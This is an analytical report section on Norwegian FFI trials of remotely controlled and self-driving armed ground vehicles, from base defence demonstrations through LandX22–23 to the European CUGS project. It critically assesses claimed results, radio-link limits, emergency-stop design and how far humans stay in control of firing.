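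In the wider field, Fraunhofer FKIE's *ELROB 2026* (2026) reports that 21 teams took part in the European Land Robot Trial at Thun, Switzerland, in June 2026, the most in the event's 20-year history. The five scenarios were reconnaissance, convoy driving, carrying supplies, rescuing casualties, and finding and disposing of unexploded ammunition. An international jury saw substantial progress in autonomy, but none of the systems fully met all the requirements. Many had significant difficulty in woods, especially in narrow passages or when something moved into their path.

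Tor struggled in much the same places, so its problems are unlikely to come only from FFI's vehicle or software. Frank Schneider, who started the trial, considers the vehicles mature but thinks a convincing combination of vehicle, software and user interface was missing. FFI's experience is similar. It bought a working vehicle in 2019 and has spent much of the time since then getting it to drive itself.

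The results are not directly comparable, because the teams at Thun used different vehicles and some had an easier navigation task. In the supply scenario, the robot maker Husarion first taught its vehicle the route, which it could then repeat. Husarion reports good results with this method and recommends it for gravel roads, farms and similar ground, but advises a review before using it on rough terrain where routes may be blocked. For open terrain, the company strongly recommends satellite corrections that give positions accurate to centimetres. Tor's system relies on neither a taught route nor these corrections.

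## Trials of remotely controlled vehicles with soldiers and industry

While developing Tor's software to handle forest, FFI also tested vehicles carrying weapons and sensors with soldiers and defence companies. In all its published trials of armed vehicles from 2018 to 2023, a person aimed and fired the weapon. Software did some of the driving in 2018, but people did all of it in later trials. Most of these trials were scripted demonstrations.

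### Base defence from 2016 to 2018

At Rena in June 2016, FFI linked Olav, a remote weapon station and a set of ground sensors in one network to protect a camp. At Ørland air base in October 2017, it added two fixed weapon stations, a guard force and a Black Hornet, a 33-gram reconnaissance drone. Mathiassen and colleagues conclude that in both experiments a few operators could control a large area, and that in the second one person could run several weapon stations. They don't give the size of the area or the number of guards it would otherwise have needed.

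The 2018 demonstration took place beside Værnes airport in central Norway, during the Trident Juncture exercise. Kongsberg supplied the weapon stations and the software that connected the systems, and three other companies brought equipment. Ten soldiers from the Home Guard, Norway's local defence force, took part. Three worked in the operations centre, four formed a reaction force and three played the intruders.

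In the scenario, the intruders have landed by boat and walk through a wood towards the base. A wildlife camera sends a picture of them to the operations centre, and the commander sends the Black Hornet to take a closer look. When the intruders come into view of the two fixed weapon stations, soldiers open fire with blanks. The commander then sends Olav up the road to fire from another angle, and finally the reaction force drives out and attacks.

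Olav also drove itself, but much more simply than Tor. An operator first drove around the area manually, and the software joined the recorded drives into a network of routes. During the demonstration, Olav received a position on that network and followed the recorded line using its navigation system. It had no obstacle avoidance, so it would have hit a truck parked on its route unless a person intervened. It also couldn't leave the network. Mathiassen and colleagues think this is enough for most base defence. That is plausible because the defenders know the ground and can record the routes in advance.

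Self-driving also let the gunner search for targets while Olav followed a recorded route. In teleoperation, the driver used the weapon station's camera to see the road, so the weapon had to point straight ahead and nobody could aim it on the move. Two soldiers in the operations centre shared the three weapon stations and switched between them as the intruders moved.

Nine of the ten runs succeeded. The other failed because the soldiers playing the enemy were in the wrong place after a communication error. The 90% success rate is not a useful measure of performance, because every run followed the same script, which the players had rehearsed seven or eight times before the visitors came. An enemy free to choose another way in might have avoided the sensors altogether. FFI had wanted to evaluate the system's operational value as well as show it to visitors, but Mathiassen and colleagues consider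 the evaluation only partly achieved because there was no time to test the system against such an enemy.

The evidence consists of the soldiers' opinions, taken from notes, a debriefing and interviews. The soldiers found the system effective after only four days of training. Their commander said it gave a "formidable" picture of the situation when it ran without problems, and thought his own platoon would clearly have done better with it. These opinions have some value because the soldiers might have to do the job themselves. However, they did not defend the same site without the system, so there is nothing to compare their performance with.

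The saving in manpower is even less certain. Six people ran the operations centre: the commander, two gunners, a drone operator, and two researchers who controlled Olav and an unmanned boat. Including the reaction force, ten people covered one small sector of the airport's surroundings. The same ten might have been able to cover a larger area, but the demonstration didn't test this.

The soldiers' main complaint about Olav was that the radio link to its weapon sometimes dropped out, even though the team had put its antennas on a lift 10 metres high. Such a failure could be critical in a real fight. The fixed weapon stations, about 50 and 150 metres from the operations centre, used fibre cables instead. A mobile weapon can cover areas out of a fixed one's view, but its connection to the gunner is weaker. The soldiers also had trouble telling which sensor had raised an alarm, and they wanted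 to keep voice radio in case the digital map failed.

### One operator for vehicle and weapon

At LandX22, a single operator drove a vehicle and fired its weapon station from one control unit, against a force playing an attacking mechanised enemy. The vehicle was most likely Siv, because Tor was busy with the autonomy experiment. Mentzoni and colleagues consider the trial successful, but the operator could not see the surroundings well enough through the experimental cameras.

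Having one operator both drive the vehicle and search for targets saves a person, but the operator will probably need to stop before searching because remote driving takes full attention. This matters little if the vehicle is to wait in a firing position, but a good deal if it is to attack alongside moving troops.

The operator used a Kongsberg control station, designed for weapon stations, to drive a vehicle from another manufacturer. The station and vehicle could work together because both supported the Interoperability Profiles, a NATO-recommended set of rules for communicating with unmanned ground vehicles.

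Such profiles let a control station work with vehicles that take different commands. One manufacturer's vehicle may take a separate speed for each track, while another's takes a throttle setting and a steering angle. A control station built for the first can't drive the second. With a common set of messages, the control station sends "forward at half speed" in the agreed format, and a translator on each vehicle turns this into commands for its motors. Connecting four control stations to five vehicles would take 20 translators if every pair needed its own, but only nine with a common format, one for each station and one for each vehicle.

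Vehicles that use the same format still behave differently. Half speed may be safe for one and too fast for another, and the operator still has to know how each one turns and brakes. A manufacturer can also leave out parts of a recommendation or interpret them differently, which again makes special translators necessary.

### Siv on a 5G network

FFI and Kongsberg continued this work at LandX23. Bentsen and colleagues explain that the earlier emergency stop used its own short-range radio, so the person holding the stop button had to stay near the vehicle. This defeats much of the purpose of an unmanned vehicle, especially an armed one. Kongsberg therefore built an emergency stop that uses the same data network as the driving controls and the weapon.

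At LandX23 that network was 5G. Siv carried a 5G router, a weapon station and a forward-facing driving camera. The control stations connected to the base station by cable, which gave the operators a secure link to the vehicle. Driving and operating the weapon were again jobs for two people, after a single operator had done both the year before.

In the first test, an operator drove Siv remotely to a point about 600 metres from the base station and back. The weapon operator reported that the controls and video were stable and the picture was good throughout. Near the base on the way back, the team triggered the emergency stop, and both the vehicle and the weapon shut down as they should.

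For the second test, the team put Siv on an open trailer and took it down the main road to find the limit of the 5G coverage. The operator lost all contact with the weapon station about 2,600 metres away, where a small group of trees blocked the line of sight to the antenna. The test did not show how far away a person can drive Siv, because nobody was driving it remotely at the time, and the longest remote drive in the tests reached less than a quarter of that distance. The link might have reached farther without the trees, and it might have failed much sooner in the middle of a forest.

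These tests are the closest thing to a measured experiment in FFI's public accounts of remotely controlled vehicles, but the only measurements are two distances. Bentsen and colleagues report no figures for video delay or lost data. Delay matters a great deal in remote driving. At 20 km/h, a half-second delay means the operator sees the view from almost three metres behind the vehicle's current position.

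If the emergency stop and the steering share a network, one failure can cut off both. The usual solution is for the control station to send a continuous signal and for the vehicle to stop by itself when the signal disappears. Bentsen and colleagues don't say whether Siv did this. The stop they describe took place near the base station, where the connection was good. They don't mention what happened to the emergency stop when contact was lost on the trailer.

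### The mud pit and Verdande

One photograph in the LandX23 report shows a UGV stuck in a mud pit that its operator had judged from the video to be crossable. A person standing there might have noticed how soft the ground was, or tested it with a boot. A camera on a low vehicle makes slopes look flatter and depth harder to see, and a weak radio link can also make the video coarse, delay it or drop frames.

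Bentsen and colleagues report that earlier trials had shown that a single video feed is not enough for safe remote driving. These trials included one at Bardufoss in northern Norway in May and June 2022 and another with the Army in the summer of 2023. Better video would help, but the capacity of the radio link limits how much the vehicle can send.

FFI's response is Verdande, a control station built with Unreal Engine 5, software for making computer games. The operator sees a three-dimensional model of the landscape and the vehicle, rather than relying on video alone. The map is already on the computer, so the vehicle only has to send its position and heading. Ten updates a second of 100 bytes each would take 8 kilobits a second, far less than a usable video stream needs. The operator can look at the vehicle from outside, see what lies behind it and steer with an Xbox controller. A compass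 and a heading indicator help prevent the common mistake of driving off in the direction the view is facing instead of the direction the vehicle is pointing.

The 2023 version of Verdande would probably not have kept the vehicle out of the mud. FFI made its landscape model from images supplied by Kartverket, the Norwegian mapping authority, and such a model shows the shape of the land but not how wet the ground is on a given day. An error in the vehicle's calculated position also puts the model of the vehicle in the wrong place on the map. The operator at LandX23 therefore used Verdande to keep track of where Siv was, and ordinary video to inspect the ground ahead.

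Some of FFI's planned additions address the mud more directly. Map layers for snow and ground moisture could warn the operator before the vehicle reaches soft ground, if the data are recent enough. An indicator would show how much the tracks are slipping, perhaps in time for the operator to reverse out.

At the demonstration, an operator used Verdande to drive Siv away from the spectators. Kongsberg then fired the weapon station with training ammunition, and the operator drove Siv back. This worked for all four groups of visitors. In the hours before the main event, the army chiefs of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden watched a trial run of the LandX23 demonstration, and the Norwegian chief, Lars Lervik, was satisfied, according to FFI. The demonstration did not test whether people drive better with Verdande than with video alone. To test that, several operators would have to drive the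 same unfamiliar route with each setup while someone counted the wrong turns, collisions and stops.

Lervik also said that Arctic Strike, the live-fire experiment in Finnmark in March 2024, was meant to find out what can work and what the army should do more of. FFI reports that the Swedish army initiated the experiment and that Swedish and Norwegian artillery and intelligence soldiers took part, along with Norwegian special forces. FFI appears not to have published driving figures for the Mission Master XT used there, or separate results for remotely driven vehicles from the LandX events of 2024 to 2026.

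### The European combat vehicle project

The largest trial in Norway was part of Combat Unmanned Ground Systems (CUGS), a European Defence Agency (EDA) project involving nine countries and 28 industry partners, with a budget of 35.5 million euros. According to the EDA project sheet *Combat Unmanned Ground System (CUGS)*, the project aimed to adapt three categories of vehicle and equip them with common modules for navigation, communication and weapon control. FFI and Kongsberg participated from Norway.

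In February 2026, FFI ran the project's ten-day Arctic trial on a snow-covered firing range near Rena. In the full scenario, small armed vehicles move through a forest, shoot down drones and attack an intruder. A larger vehicle supports them with a mortar, and the operators sit in an armoured vehicle several kilometres away. The participants demonstrated parts of this scenario. Norway contributed a THeMIS with a Kongsberg weapon station and a radar for detecting drones. FFI says the trial included both self-driving and remotely operated vehicles, but does not say which ones drove themselves, how far they went or how often an operator took over.

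*EDA CUGS progress meeting* (2026), by Demcon, a company in the project, states that the Arctic demonstrator can operate at temperatures down to −18 °C. This temperature limit does not show how well a vehicle navigates in snow.

The trial was more informative about the problems that arise when many manufacturers work together. David Kolden, the FFI researcher who coordinated it, says that the interface on some vehicles or subsystems did not fit the system controlling the operation, so the engineers had to build "bridges" between them. Participants also understood the same words differently, and misunderstandings persisted after long discussions of the details. A shared message format can't prevent this, because a message can arrive correctly and still be misinterpreted. For example, one team might take "stop" to mean that the vehicle halts, while another takes it to mean that the weapon shuts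 down too.

An enemy would deliberately cause worse radio interference than the accidental interference before the trial. Radio had also been the weak point in 2018, with one armed vehicle on a small site. With more vehicles, more people depend on the same frequencies. The CUGS scenario also places the operators several kilometres away, farther than the 2,600 metres at which the 5G link to Siv failed.

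Sven Bjerke, a lieutenant colonel at FFI, called the demonstration a small step and said that the combat scenario was still far away. He expects armies to use UGVs for logistics, surveillance and medical support before they use them in combat. This order makes sense given FFI's own trials, because a supply vehicle can follow a known road and wait if its link fails, while an armed vehicle has to reach a useful position under threat and is of little use there if the gunner loses the video image.

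Bjerke also says that armies can't treat such vehicles as disposable, because they become more expensive as the technology improves. The LandX23 report, which he co-wrote, nevertheless justifies armed UGVs partly on the ground that they are expendable and can take exposed firing positions in place of soldiers. The two views are partly compatible, since a commander may willingly lose an expensive vehicle to save a life. But an army with only a few vehicles can't accept such losses often, and it may start keeping them out of the exposed positions they were bought for.

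The project's final demonstration, which was planned for Italy in autumn 2026, has taken place. Analisi Difesa's *Progetto CUGS* (2026) carries an announcement of the event by Leonardo, the Italian company that coordinated the project, but the announcement doesn't include a date or location. Vehicles from Italy, Estonia, Poland, Germany and Finland took part in three simulated scenarios, together with a French reconnaissance drone and loitering munitions, which are weapons that circle in the air until they have a target. The command post was several kilometres away. The equipment listed includes a THeMIS, this time with a French weapon system, but nothing Norwegian.

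Leonardo, the project's coordinator, says in a press release that the tests confirmed full interoperability, but the release gives no success rates or counts of human interventions. If the claim is right, the partners solved many of the problems Kolden described in February. But the engineers had spent three years adapting these systems to each other, so the result doesn't show that a new manufacturer's vehicle could join without new bridges. Bjerke expects that difficulty to remain until industry adopts open standards.

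The role of people in the firing is less clear than in FFI's trials. Leonardo says that the systems could move, find and classify targets, and engage them autonomously, while operators supervised constantly and could take control at any moment. It calls this "human-in-the-loop", a term that usually means a weapon can't fire until a person approves. Supervision with the option to step in is a weaker safeguard, because an attack may go ahead if the operator is too slow or the radio link fails. It is unclear from the announcement which arrangement applied, or whether any weapon fired, since the threats were simulated. At Trident Juncture and LandX23, a gunner chose the target and fired, even when Olav's software was driving.

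Kemp (2026), in *Trans-European iMUGS2 uncrewed systems programme set for three-day exercise in 2028*, reports that another European programme, iMUGS2, will bring unmanned ground vehicles back to Norway for its final exercise in 2028. The programme has 29 partners from 15 EU countries.
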